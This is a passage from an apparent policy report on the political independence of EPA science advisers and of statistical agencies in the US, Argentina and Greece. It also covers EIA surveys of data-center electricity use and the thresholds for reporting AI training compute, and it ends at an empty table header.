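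Members of the Science Advisory Board also lost influence. *‘Do what y’all need to do’* (Reilly, 2025) reports that the board annoyed Trump's appointees by criticizing several of their draft rules. Wheeler then took away ordinary members' say over which proposals deserved a review, a move some of them saw as revenge.

Michael Regan, Biden's administrator, dismissed everyone on both committees in March 2021 and later reappointed some of them. He cited the ruling against the grant ban and the loss of the particle panel. The stated aim was to "reverse deficiencies" in the earlier appointments (Guillén 2026, *Zeldin rebuilds Science Advisory Board*). Two of the dismissed members, the consultant Tony Cox and the statistician Stanley Young, sued, arguing that the new committees broke the balance rule because nobody on them represented industry. A federal court ruled for the EPA in 2022.

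Trump's second administration dismissed the members of both committees on 28 January 2025, before the new administrator, Lee Zeldin, had taken office. Reilly obtained about 100 pages of internal emails and found no discussion of the reasons. About an hour before the notices went out, a senior appointee wrote, "Do what y'all need to do". The career official who ran the committees' staff office and had to send the notices learned of the decision that day. Some advisers were only months into three-year terms.

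In March the EPA (2025) said it had acted to "reverse the politicization" of the committees under Biden. It invited nominations on the same day it announced what it called the most consequential day of deregulation in American history. Reilly notes that the administration identified no specific irregularity in Regan's appointments. Regan had given more specific reasons for dismissing everyone, but the court had struck down a policy on who could join, and EPA officials could have applied the corrected policy to new vacancies instead.

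In May 2025 Trump signed an executive order, "Restoring Gold Standard Science", telling agencies to rely on research that is reproducible, open about its uncertainties and free of conflicts of interest. Few scientists object to those aims. As with the committees, the argument is mostly about who applies the rule. The order has each agency head put a political appointee in charge of dealing with alleged violations, and thousands of scientists signed an open letter warning that officials could use the order to reject findings they disliked. Its defenders can answer that someone has to enforce standards, and that the old system had let weak research through.

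### The appointments of 2026

Zeldin appointed members to the clean-air committee on 9 March 2026, after more than 13 months without a committee, and to the Science Advisory Board on 17 April. EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members to the Clean Air Scientific Advisory* (2026) and *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members to the Science Advisory Board* (2026) list the members' employers. For the board, the first two rows below use the count in Bloomberg Law's *EPA Chief Zeldin Names New Members of Science Advisory Board* (2026).

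| Main employer | Clean-air committee | Science Advisory Board |
|---|---|---|
| University | 0 | 21 |
| Industrial company | 2 | 5 |
| State environmental agency | 2 | 3 |
| Water or sewage utility | 0 | 2 |
| Consultancy, medical practice or other | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 7 | 37 |

Cox sits on both committees and chairs the clean-air one, as he did during Trump's first term. Young is also on the clean-air committee. Its two industry members work for the steelmaker Nucor and for Orion Engineered Carbons, which makes carbon black. Of the board's five industry members, two come from Chemours and one each from ExxonMobil, Dow and Corteva.

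The EPA promised "rigorous, independent, evidence-based" advice and said that appointing two state officials would give a stronger voice to the states, which have to carry out the standards. This is a fair argument because state officials know what monitoring and enforcement involve. *Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel* (Reilly and Guillén, 2026) points out that university researchers usually fill most of the clean-air committee's seats and that the nominees included many of them. Critics of the appointments also objected that each committee included someone who disputes mainstream climate science.

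University scientists hold 57 percent of the seats on the board and none on the committee whose advice carries more weight in court. We would expect this if the administration cared most about the seats with legal consequences, but two sets of appointments are a small sample.

The state members also have a conflict of interest, which is missing from the argument over grants and industry. One works for the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, which is asking the Supreme Court to overturn the EPA's current limit on fine particles. The other works for Indiana's environmental agency, and Indiana has joined the same case. Neither scientist necessarily shares their employer's view, but a scientist with an EPA grant could say the same about the EPA.

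### Two readings of the fine-particle studies

The limit on fine particles shows how much a change of advisers can matter. Each study like the Six Cities research reports the average concentration its subjects breathed, and the evidence is usually strongest near that average. The EPA has to turn these averages into one limit.

In 2020 the particle limit was 12 micrograms per cubic metre, and the clean-air committee, chaired by Cox, could not agree whether to change it. Some members thought the link between particles and deaths at such levels was too uncertain. Others pointed to studies that found harm below 12. Wheeler sided with the first group. The main American studies that used ground monitors each reported an average particle level, and the mean of those averages was 13.5. Wheeler gave weight to the fact that the limit was already below that.

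The committee that Regan appointed reviewed the question again and unanimously found 12 too high. A majority recommended a limit of 8 to 10, while a minority considered 10 to 11 adequate. In March 2024 Regan set the limit at 9, reasoning that it should be slightly below 9.3, the lowest average in any key study. He also gave more weight than Wheeler had to studies that combine monitor readings with other estimates of pollution.

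Opponents said that politics had changed without any change in the science. In the Kentucky Attorney General's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, 25 states argue that the EPA had only two new studies based on ground monitors, only one of which reported an average below 12. Those two studies could hardly have justified a change by Wheeler's method, so the new limit depended on a different way of reading the evidence. Even if one study had an average of 9.3 and the other exactly 12, the combined average would stay above 12 as long as the original 13.5 came from at least two studies.

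That does not make it unscientific. If people who breathe 9.3 micrograms die sooner than people who breathe cleaner air, a study of a city at 17 does not show that 9.3 is safe. Averaging the two figures gives a number with no clear connection to safety. But basing the limit on the lowest average gives great influence to a single study, which may be flawed. Choosing between these methods means deciding how cautious to be, which is the kind of decision the Red Book's committee wanted agencies to make in advance.

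New evidence persuaded at least one scientist whose change of view is harder to attribute to the change of government. Two scientists served on the committee for both reviews. The D.C. Circuit notes that one of them supported keeping the limit at 12 in the first review but found it inadequate in the second, based on the latest evidence. The unanimous vote of a new committee is weaker evidence that the science changed minds, because Regan had chosen its members.

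Even so, the evidence did not require a limit of exactly 9. Regulators judge an area by its most polluted monitor, while the studies report averages for many people, so a limit can be higher than a study's average and still keep most people's exposure below that average. The EPA had calculated that this would generally hold for a limit 15 to 18 percent above the average, or 10.7 to 11.0 for a study with an average of 9.3. Industry groups therefore argued for 10. The EPA answered that it also wanted to protect people who live where the air is dirtiest. The court found this judgment permissible, but did not find that it was the only permissible one.

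### A standard its own agency disowned

The EPA defended the limit of 9 in court in December 2024. After Trump returned to office, it asked for time to review the rule and said it planned to write a new one. In November 2025 it instead asked the judges to strike the rule down. Vargas (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, describes this as part of a pattern in which the administration asked courts to cancel its predecessor's rules, which would spare it from publishing a proposal and answering comments.

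The judges unanimously refused on 26 June 2026. The EPA had argued that it could not change a limit before the usual five-year review without a "thorough review" of the evidence, and that it should have considered costs. The court held that the "thorough review" requirement applies only to the five-year reviews, and that the Supreme Court had already settled the question of costs.

The clean-air committee's advice helped the rule survive in court. The D.C. Circuit listed the committee's unanimous recommendation among the reasons that justified changing course. When some states claimed that Biden's climate policy had driven the decision, the court observed that they had not accused the committee of improper motives. The administration had dismissed the committee's members 17 months before the ruling, but their advice was already part of the record on which the judges had to decide the case.

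The limit was still in force in mid-November (Jones 2026, *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling*). Before it can be enforced, the EPA must name the areas that exceed it. In July a federal judge found that the agency had broken the law by failing to do so, and ordered it to finish by 6 February 2027 (Silva 2026, *EPA violated key soot standard in Clean Air Act, court rules*). States with such areas will then have 18 months to submit plans for cleaning up the air. The 25 states and a group of business associations have asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The associations made their request on 28 August (Chemnick 2026, *Industry asks Supreme Court to scuttle Biden soot standards*).

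The ruling may also help the current administration. A lawyer quoted by Bracewell (2026) pointed out that the EPA now knows it can reopen a limit early without a full review. Zeldin could ask the new clean-air committee about fine particles and propose a weaker standard. The EPA would still have to explain why it read the studies differently from the last committee, and judges would have to decide how much weight to give the new committee's support.

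The lawyer at Foley Hoag worried that repeated overhauls might lead courts to question the advisers' objectivity and defer to them less. There is no sign of that in the June ruling, but it concerned an older committee. Each administration will have a reason to replace the committee if courts continue to defer to any that is properly appointed, but if courts stop deferring, good advice will lose some of its protection in court as well as bad advice.

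### Advisers without an agency

Scientists have twice continued advising the EPA after it dismissed them. In October 2019, a year after Wheeler disbanded the particle panel, its former members met in Virginia with support from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. Chris Zarba, who had run the EPA's office for its science committees, helped organize the meeting. The group recommended lowering the yearly limit from 12 micrograms per cubic meter to between 8 and 10.

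Wheeler kept the limit at 12, so the panel did not change the decision it had met to influence. But its detailed assessment of the evidence was available to a later administration that wanted one. In the next review, a majority of the official committee also recommended 8 to 10. Some of the same people were involved, so this was not independent confirmation. Lianne Sheppard, a biostatistician on the 2019 panel, chaired the official committee under Biden, and the panel's chairman, Christopher Frey, became head of the EPA's research office.

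In July 2026 the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Environmental Protection Network, a group made up mostly of former EPA staff, announced a similar effort. *Dismissed EPA science advisers reconvene under nonprofits* (Borst, 2026) reports that the two groups were recruiting former members for an Independent Clean Air Scientific Advisory Group to do the official committee's work in parallel. They were also reviving a panel on children's health, whose official version had been inactive since its members' terms ran out in February.

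The new group has not yet had a chance to influence a major decision. The official committee will probably take up lead, ozone and nitrogen oxides first. The EPA must explain why it disagrees with its own committee. It has no such duty to a private group, but it does have to respond to significant comments on a proposed rule. Opponents of a rule can also use the group's reports in court. But the group's sponsors openly criticize the administration, so the EPA can easily dismiss the group as partisan, even if its members know the subject better than the official advisers.

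### Limiting the administrator's choice

Congress could keep an administrator from choosing the whole committee, as it already does for pesticides. The administrator must select the seven permanent members of the EPA's scientific panel on pesticides from 12 candidates, six nominated by the National Institutes of Health and six by the National Science Foundation.

In the earlier example, 20 percent of qualified scientists supported the existing limit. If the two bodies drew their 12 nominees at random, an administrator looking for four supporters would find them only about 21 percent of the time. That compares with 3 percent for a committee drawn entirely at random and near certainty if the administrator could choose freely. However, the president appoints the heads of both nominating bodies and could pressure them too.

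Longer terms would also help by slowing turnover. If the seven members of the clean-air committee served staggered seven-year terms, and an administrator could dismiss them only for misconduct, one seat would open each year. A new president would need four years to appoint a majority. Two administrations with opposite aims would then have to work with some of the same advisers, as they did by chance with the scientist who changed position on fine particles. The limit on dismissals would also have protected Wheeler's committee from Regan, including any members who lacked the necessary expertise.

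If a law gave an AI regulator a small scientific committee and required courts to respect its advice, companies and governments would have similar reasons to fight over the seats. Many of the best candidates would have worked for AI developers or taken their research money. Excluding all of them might leave too few people who understand the models. Excluding only those with one kind of funding would draw the same objection that critics made to Pruitt's ban.

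## Does legal independence protect unwelcome numbers? Statistical agencies

The head of the EPA can dismiss the agency's scientific advisers at will. Many countries give their official statisticians more protection, because every government has a stake in the figures for unemployment, inflation and debt. The United Nations set out what this protection should achieve in its *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics*, which its Statistical Commission adopted in 1994 and the General Assembly endorsed in 2014. Under the principles, agencies should choose their methods on professional grounds, explain them publicly, release results impartially and keep data on individuals and companies confidential. The principles are not binding, so the protection statisticians have depends on national law.

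### What each protection prevents

A fixed term is meant to stop a new government from replacing the head of an agency as soon as it takes office. The commissioner of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) serves a four-year term, which can run from one presidency into the next. But a fixed term protects the commissioner only to the extent that the law limits dismissal. The 1884 law that created the bureau, quoted in the American Statistical Association's *Press Coverage of Firing of BLS Commissioner McEntarfer, August–September 2025* (2025), sets the term at four years "unless sooner removed" and names no grounds for removal.

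Published methods make it hard to change a calculation quietly. For example, the BLS can't survey new companies until long after they open, so it uses a model to estimate how many jobs they add, net of the jobs lost when other companies close. It publishes the model's contribution every month and later publishes what the contribution should have been, so anyone can check whether the errors favour the party in power.

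A release calendar makes it harder for officials to hold bad news until after an election. Manning and Mance explain in *Recent Developments in Current Employment Statistics* that the monthly jobs report normally comes out on the third Friday after the week that includes the 12th. Officials could still delay it, but everyone who trades on the figures would notice.

Limits on early access stop ministers from preparing their own account of a figure, or pressing for a different one, before its release. American rules let the president see the jobs figures the evening before but bar officials from commenting until after the release. In June 2018 President Donald Trump, whose economic adviser had already told him the numbers, tweeted about an hour before the release that he was looking forward to them. Traders correctly took this as a hint that the numbers were good. British ministers could once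 see official statistics up to 24 hours early, but the Office for National Statistics ended this for its own figures in 2017.

Confidentiality laws protect the people and companies that supply the data. In the United States, the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2002 (CIPSEA) covers information that an agency collects under a promise to use it only for statistics. The agency may not give identifiable records to a tax collector, a regulator or a prosecutor without the supplier's consent. An employee who deliberately discloses them can face five years in prison and a fine of $250,000. The law covers BLS surveys and some Energy Information Administration surveys. It also makes it harder for an official to identify and pressure the companies that supplied an unwelcome figure.

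Congress can suspend such laws. William Seltzer and Margo Anderson found that in 1943 the Census Bureau gave the Treasury the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, after a wartime act had lifted the bureau's confidentiality rules.

Britain also has a statistics regulator. A 2007 act set up the UK Statistics Authority, whose regulatory office checks statistics against a published code and can rebuke ministers who misuse them. In September 2017 the authority's chairman, David Norgrove, wrote to the foreign secretary, Boris Johnson, calling his claim that leaving the European Union would give Britain back control of £350 million a week "a clear misuse of official statistics". The authority can't fine or dismiss anyone, and Johnson did not withdraw the claim. The authority also oversees the Office for National Statistics, so it is not fully separate from the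 statisticians it regulates. The nearest American equivalent is the chief statistician, who works in the president's budget office.

An agency can suffer two kinds of damage, and these protections prevent one better than the other. The first is that someone falsifies its numbers or stops it from producing them. The second is that people stop believing its numbers even though they are sound.

### Why job figures change

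Each month the BLS asks about 121,000 businesses and government agencies how many people they employ. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Current Employment Survey Monthly Revisions* (2025), the BLS calculates how fast employment grew at those that reported two months in a row. It then applies that rate to the previous month's total, adds an estimate for new and closed businesses, and adjusts for seasonal patterns such as school holidays.

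The first estimate appears before many employers have answered. Manning and Mance, who work at the BLS, write that collecting the first replies takes 9 to 16 days. In 2024, an average of 60 percent of participating employers replied in time for the first estimate, 89 percent for the second and 91 percent for the third.

Suppose that employers with 60 of every 100 jobs in the sample reply on time and report a 0.1 percent increase in employment. The country has about 160 million jobs, so the first estimate is a gain of 160,000. Employers with another 30 jobs reply late and report a 0.1 percent cut. Overall growth is now (60 × 0.1 − 30 × 0.1)/90, or 0.033 percent, and the estimated gain falls to about 53,000.

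The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2025), published on the morning of 1 August 2025, contained two unusually large revisions:

| Change in jobs | Previous estimate | Estimate of 1 August |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | +144,000 | +19,000 |
| June 2025 | +147,000 | +14,000 |
| July 2025 | None | +73,000 |

The revisions removed 258,000 jobs from the count for May and June. Nearly half of the reduction came from government employers, mostly state and local schools, which often report late. The June figure kept falling, to a loss of 13,000 jobs in the September estimate and 20,000 by the following March (nteract, *The Jobs Report Has a Second Draft*).

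The June figure changed by 160,000 between the first and third estimates, about three times the average change since 2003. That was only 0.1 percent of all jobs, but a small error in the total can turn a month of growth into a month of losses. Decker (2026) found in *Measuring Payroll Employment* that recalculated seasonal adjustments accounted for less than 10 percent of the private-sector revisions in 2025. Most of the rest came from new data, such as late replies.

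### The dismissal of August 2025

Trump said the same day that the numbers were "rigged" to make him look bad, and dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, whom the Senate had confirmed by 86 votes to 8 in January 2024. Treasury & Risk's *Former BLS chief recounts shock of getting fired over jobs data* (2025) reproduces the White House's two-sentence email, which gave no reason for the dismissal.

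McEntarfer could not have set the figures, because career staff compile them and the commissioner does not see them until the report is final. The Indiana Lawyer's *Labor statistics agency aims to calm furor after Trump fires commissioner* quotes William Beach, who ran the bureau in Trump's first term, calling the accusation "just not possible". A commissioner could try to bias a report's wording, delay it or change the statistical methods. Changing the methods would require the help of many career staff, and the change would be noticeable. The results would also be checked each year against the tax records that nearly all employers file with their states.

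Trump's account of the previous year did not fit the record either. He accused McEntarfer of faking job growth to help Kamala Harris win the 2024 election, noting that the bureau had overestimated job growth by 818,000. But the BLS announced that error in August 2024, more than two months before the vote, when it was bad news for Harris.

The Association of Public Data Users (APDU, 2025) argued that the president had no legal right to fire McEntarfer because "disliking the data is not a qualifying reason" to remove a commissioner during a four-year term. The words "unless sooner removed" give that argument little support, and she did not get the job back.

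### What happened to the numbers

The fixed term did not protect the commissioner, but the bureau kept to its release calendar and published methods. The next jobs report came out on 5 September as scheduled. Four days later the BLS published a preliminary estimate that it had overcounted jobs in March 2025 by 911,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026) gave a final figure of 862,000, or 0.5 percent of all jobs, compared with an average error of 0.2 percent over the previous ten years. Reuters reported that the same update cut job growth for 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. The bureau would probably not have published these figures if it had been trying to please the president.

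The tax records also provide a test of whether anyone inflated the monthly estimates after McEntarfer left. If someone had, the next comparison should have shown a large overcount. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026) put the overcount for March 2026 at only 79,000, or 0.1 percent. Some larger errors partly cancelled out in that total, including an overcount of about 155,000 in retail and an undercount of 135,000 in transport and warehousing. The BLS had also improved its model of new and closed businesses. Even so, the small total is good evidence that nobody was adding jobs to the estimates to please the White House.

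Publicity probably helped protect the bureau. The American Statistical Association counted 86 news outlets covering the dismissal in its first four days, and thinks the coverage helped block E.J. Antoni, Trump's first choice as a replacement and an economist who had criticized the BLS. Less famous statistics do not get this protection. In 2005 the Justice Department removed Lawrence Greenfeld, the head of its statistics bureau, after he refused to alter a summary of survey results on traffic stops. The association found only about eight articles on that case. It found 11 articles and some public radio coverage when the administration removed the head of education statistics in February 2025, halfway through a six-year term.

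The Senate confirmed a new commissioner, Brett Matsumoto, on 7 August 2026. Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, notes that he had worked at the bureau since 2015 and private economists welcomed the choice. The vote was 51 to 47, but it covered dozens of nominees at once, so it is a poor measure of senators' views of him. Hours earlier, the BLS had published its largest downward revisions since the ones that led to McEntarfer's dismissal. Matsumoto has promised that career staff will approve any change of method, and that the bureau will announce it in advance with the research behind it.

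That promise depends on career staff who can refuse an improper request, and their job protections come from outside statistics law. The administration plans to remove those protections from about 50,000 federal employees it classes as influencing policy. Erica Groshen, a former commissioner, told Mutikani that statisticians do not influence policy in that sense, but she fears the administration will include them. Some staff were already worried in August 2025, when one told Government Executive (2025) that by doing their work "we might put our leadership or colleagues in jeopardy".

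Legal independence does little for a statistical agency that cannot pay for its surveys, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics has lost more data to shortages of money and staff than to any known interference. According to the American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025), the bureau's 2025 budget of $704 million bought 14 percent less than its 2009 budget. For 2026, the administration asked Congress for $648 million, with 10 percent fewer staff than in 2024. By then the bureau had lost an estimated 22 percent of its staff. It collected fewer consumer prices and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. The administration also disbanded its outside advisory committees. During the 43-day government shutdown in autumn 2025, the bureau could not collect data for October's unemployment rate, which left the first gap in that series.

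### Argentina's price index

In Argentina, officials did get control of the numbers. Guillermo Moreno, the secretary of domestic trade, wanted the national statistics institute, INDEC, to tell him which shops it visited to collect prices. Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the consumer price index, refused because the law made that information confidential. The government removed her in January 2007 and put people it trusted in charge of the index. The government had a financial motive as well as a political one, because payments on some of its bonds rose with official inflation.

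The economist Alberto Cavallo (2013) measured the effect in *Online and Official Price Indexes*. From October 2007 to March 2011, his software recorded the prices on a large Argentine supermarket's website every day. He combined them into an index, weighting them by product type as a statistical agency would. His index rose by about 20 percent a year, while the official one rose by about 8 percent. Over the whole period, those rates compound to increases of about 86 percent and 30 percent.

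Supermarket websites do not list rents or bus fares, so Cavallo tested whether online prices were a fair guide to inflation by comparing online indexes with official figures in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela. The online index followed official inflation closely in all four countries, so the method was unlikely to explain the gap between online and official inflation in Argentina.

The confidentiality law gave Bevacqua a reason to refuse Moreno, but it did not protect her job. The most useful check came from outside Argentina's statistical system, because Cavallo, working in the United States, could collect the prices without anyone's permission. Economists in Argentina took more risk. In 2011 the government fined private firms for publishing their own inflation estimates, and opposition members of Congress, who had immunity, began to publish an average of those estimates on the firms'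 behalf. In 2013 the International Monetary Fund censured Argentina over its data, its first censure of any member. INDEC launched a new index in 2016, after a change of government. Outsiders could check a government's claims about an AI model similarly, but only if they can use the model themselves.

The current dispute at INDEC is about an index that still reflects what households bought about two decades ago. The government has postponed an updated version. Política Argentina's *Los cuestionamientos de Milei al INDEC reavivan los temores por la autonomía* (2026) links renewed fears for the institute's independence to that delay, the departure of INDEC head Marco Lavagna, and President Javier Milei's attacks on its economic activity figures. A government spokesman admitted in September that the methods needed updating but ruled out an update because an election year was close, according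 to Ámbito's *INDEC*. In December the social researcher Agustín Salvia said in Ámbito's *Agustín Salvia cuestionó la metodología del INDEC* that the institute was not autonomous and worked like a government department.

El Ancasti's *La inflación acumulada habría sido 15,5 puntos mayor con el índice actualizado* reports an estimate by the firm Qualy that prices would have risen by 344.3 percent since December 2023 under the postponed index, 15.5 points more than the official figure. That makes the price level only 3.6 percent higher (4.443 divided by 4.288). By contrast, prices in 2011 would have been about 43 percent higher by Cavallo's measure than by the official one. Qualy could also estimate the effect of the delay because the new method is known, whereas in 2007 the government hid what it was doing. But Argentines who remember the earlier fraud have good reason to suspect any delay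 that makes inflation look lower.

### Greece's deficit

The Greek government prosecuted Andreas Georgiou, a statistician whose numbers were right. In 2009 the government expected a budget deficit of 3.7 percent of GDP. A new government raised the estimate to 12.5 percent that October, and it reached 13.6 percent by April 2010. Georgiou, an economist from the International Monetary Fund, took over the national statistics office, ELSTAT, in August 2010. In November he raised the estimate to 15.4 percent, partly because ELSTAT now counted some loss-making state companies previously left out. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, had repeatedly questioned Greek data but accepted the new figures without reservations.

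Georgiou's critics accused him of inflating the deficit to justify harsh spending cuts, and in 2013 prosecutors charged him with a felony. Greece had agreed to its first rescue loans, and the cuts that came with them, in May 2010, three months before Georgiou arrived. His figure therefore could not have prompted those cuts, though it could have been used to defend later ones. Courts threw the case out several times before it ended in 2019.

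In 2017 a Greek appeals court did convict Georgiou of a lesser offence, sending the figures to Eurostat without letting ELSTAT's board vote on them, and gave him a two-year suspended sentence. The European code of practice for statistics makes the head of a statistical office solely responsible for its methods and releases, so the court punished him for using the independence the code was meant to guarantee. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that his trial had been unfair, because Greece's highest court had not explained why it refused to ask the EU's court about the relevant European law.

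Georgiou served his full five-year term, so the protection against early removal that failed in Washington worked in Greece. Eurostat's review also protected the numbers, because a Greek minister could not overrule it. Neither kept Georgiou out of court. The next chief statistician knows that a correct figure can lead to years of trials, and may be tempted to choose whichever of two defensible methods gives the more welcome figure, which no review would catch.

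### How distrust reaches the data

Statistical agencies depend on people to answer their questions, so a loss of trust can make their numbers less accurate. The BLS payroll survey is voluntary in most states. After McEntarfer's dismissal, Katharine Abraham, another former commissioner, worried more that fewer people would reply than that a new head would rig the numbers. Someone who thinks the data are rigged may see no point in taking part. The figures then become less reliable, which makes the accusation of rigging easier to believe.

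Response rates were falling long before Trump attacked the BLS. The share of selected employers that supply data for the payroll survey fell from about 58 percent before 2020 to 43 percent in 2024. The response rate for the household survey, which produces the unemployment rate, fell from 90 percent in 2013 to 67 percent in July 2025, according to the investment firm NISA. If the BLS contacts the same number of employers, the drop from 58 to 43 percent raises the random error in its payroll estimates by about 16 percent, because random error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of responses.

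A larger sample would reduce the random error. The BLS estimated in 2015 that it could add 85,000 employer accounts for $16 million a year, or about 2 percent of its present budget. But a larger sample would not correct the bias that arises if companies that refuse to answer are growing more slowly than those that agree, and Decker's results suggest that something like this may be happening. The model of new and closed businesses caused only 14 percent of the large error for March 2025, so the rest probably came mainly from missing or inaccurate replies to the survey itself.

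Low response and large monthly revisions are separate problems, although critics of the BLS often treat them as one. When an employer answers late, the BLS revises its estimate, which becomes more accurate. Trump dismissed McEntarfer over revisions of this kind. If an employer never answers, the BLS has nothing to revise, and the estimate may be biased without anyone noticing until the tax records arrive.

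Legal independence does little to keep people answering surveys. Britain has a statistics regulator and has ended early access to its main economic figures. The Office for National Statistics still suspended its usual unemployment estimates in October 2023 because fewer than one in five households were answering the survey.

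## Who can compel companies to report? Energy statistics and data centers

Falling response rates do less damage when the law requires companies to respond. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the Department of Energy, can require energy producers and large energy users to answer its questions. Congress wanted an agency with that power after a crisis in which the government had little data of its own.

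In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut their output and stopped selling to the United States, and the world price of oil roughly quadrupled within a few months. American officials had to divide scarce fuel among regions and industries, but they relied on the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, for figures on oil stocks. Many Americans suspected oil companies of holding back oil to raise prices. Officials could not confirm or refute this, because their figures came from the companies themselves.

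A 1974 law let the government demand the data directly, and in 1977 Congress created EIA to collect it. Under the law's main provision, anyone "engaged in any phase of energy supply or major energy consumption" must give EIA's administrator the records he or she requires. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley quoted this provision in a letter to EIA (Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, 2026). Congress was thinking mainly of oil companies and factories, but a large data center can use as much electricity as a city, which makes it a major consumer too. EIA therefore needed no new law to question data centers' owners.

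The 1977 law also protects what EIA publishes. No other federal official has to approve its data, analysis or forecasts (EIA, 2026), so an energy secretary has no right to hold back a forecast of rising electricity prices. But the administrator has no fixed term, so the president can dismiss one whose figures are unwelcome. The rule also doesn't cover EIA's questionnaires. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, the White House budget office must approve any that EIA sends to ten or more people or companies, so a president can still prevent EIA from collecting a figure.

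### The emergency survey of 2024

The first computing companies that EIA tried to compel to report were cryptocurrency miners, whose computers compete to solve numerical puzzles and earn new coins. In early 2024, EIA estimated that miners used between 0.6 and 2.3 percent of the country's electricity, a wide range for grid planners. It asked the budget office for emergency permission to make 82 mining companies report their electricity use monthly for six months, and received it within days.

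Normally an agency must publish its survey plan and take comments for 60 days. It then publishes a second notice, sends the plan to the budget office and takes comments for another 30 days. It can skip these steps only if it shows that it cannot wait, for example because the delay would probably harm the public. To show this, EIA pointed out that the price of bitcoin had risen by about 50 percent in three months, which encouraged mining, and that a cold spell in January had strained the grid.

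The Texas Blockchain Council, a trade group, and the mining company Riot Platforms sued on 22 February 2024. A federal judge in Texas halted the survey the next day, finding that the plaintiffs would probably be able to show there was no emergency. On 1 March EIA agreed to abandon the survey and destroy any answers it had received.

The miners won on procedure. The judge did not find that EIA lacked the power to question them, and EIA could still start again with a public notice. EIA had tried to save about three months and lost all the data as a result. Its case for haste was weak, since bitcoin's price had been volatile for years and the cold spell had ended before the survey began.

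### From pilots to Form EIA-872

EIA has been more patient with data centers, although the need for figures is greater. *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate that data centers used about 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4 percent of US electricity. The laboratory expects that share to reach between 6.7 and 12 percent by 2028 (Maksimov, *Information Is Power*, 2026). A utility that builds for the wrong end of that range may run short of power or leave its customers paying for power stations nobody needs.

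On 25 March 2026, EIA began three pilot studies, in Texas, in Washington state, and in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies with data centers in these areas and asked each to report on at least one site. The questions covered energy sources, electricity use, servers and cooling. Companies could decline to answer. EIA's administrator, Tristan Abbey, explained in a letter to Warren (EIA, 2026) that the agency was running the pilots under the budget office's general permission for testing questionnaires, which allows only voluntary surveys. The results would not count as official statistics. Abbey planned a second round in at least three more states by the end of September, followed by a compulsory national survey.

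Refusals could badly distort a voluntary survey of data centers, because a few companies own much of the capacity. Suppose one company uses a quarter of all data-center electricity and declines to take part. Statisticians may have no similar company to substitute for it. If they leave it out, their total will be 25 percent too low, even if every other company replies.

EIA published its plan for the national survey on 27 November. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that EIA would send Form EIA-872 each year to every data center whose computing equipment has a design capacity of at least 1 megawatt. EIA expects about 1,400 respondents to spend a total of 12,200 hours on the form. At EIA's rate of $94.94 an hour, that comes to about $830 each, which is trivial for a company that runs a data center. Comments are due by 26 January 2027.

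It is still unclear whether companies will have to answer, which matters much more than the wording of any one question. Voltgrid News found no statement on this in the notice, and no list of questions. Abbey's letter and the 1974 law both suggest that the survey will be compulsory, but EIA has not yet committed to that in the formal proposal.

The form also has to go through the second notice and pass the budget office's review. EIA plans to run the survey in 2027 and ask about the previous year, so the first results will be for 2026. That delay is acceptable for planning power stations, which take years to build, but it makes the survey a poor source of warnings about AI.

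### Counting from the other side of the meter

Utilities also know how much electricity data centers buy. In early December the United States enacted the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which deals mainly with permits for energy projects. *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (Blum, 2026) reported its passage on 1 December, and *Trump signs permitting reform bill targeting energy costs and project delays* (Associated Press, 2026) reported its signing two days later. According to *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, the act requires EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, the yearly report on sales and prices that utilities already have to file.

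The two forms could be checked against each other. If the data centers in one state report using 12 terawatt-hours and generating 2 of those on site, the utilities should report selling them about 10. If the utilities report 13, either some operators have understated their use or the two forms count different sites. Abbey's pilots included questions about on-site generation, which Form 861 alone would miss.

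### What electricity cannot show

Even perfect energy statistics would reveal little about which AI models companies are building. American officials once proposed 10^26 operations as the size at which a training run would have to be reported. Chips common in 2024 could plausibly average 4 × 10^14 operations a second and draw 1.4 kilowatts each, including their share of the cooling. At those rates, a run of that size takes about 69 million chip-hours and 97 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which a 100-megawatt data center uses in 40 days. The site's yearly total would be the same whether the chips spent those 40 days training a model or answering users' questions.

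The European Union has separate rules for data centers and for models. Since 2024, operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment have had to report their energy use, water use and reuse of waste heat to a European database. The threshold is half of EIA's and the questions are broader, but the EU wrote the rules to improve energy efficiency, and they do not require operators to report which models are trained at a site.

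The EU's AI Act instead requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model's training exceeds 10^25 operations, or after the developer learns that it will. On the assumptions above, a 100-megawatt data center could complete such a run in about four days. Officials learn from the notice that a very large model exists, wherever the developer trained it, if the developer wants to sell it in Europe. They may not learn of a dangerous model that needed less computing, or of models that a developer keeps for its own use outside Europe.

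The US Commerce Department proposed a more demanding rule in September 2024. Companies would have reported every quarter on training runs above 10^26 operations, including any planned for the next six months, and on very large computing clusters. They would also have answered questions about how they protected their models from theft and what their safety tests had found. The department expected the rule to cover at most about 15 companies. It proposed the rule under an executive order by President Joe Biden, which President Donald Trump revoked in January 2025, before the department had adopted the rule.

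| Reporting rule | What it reveals about AI | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
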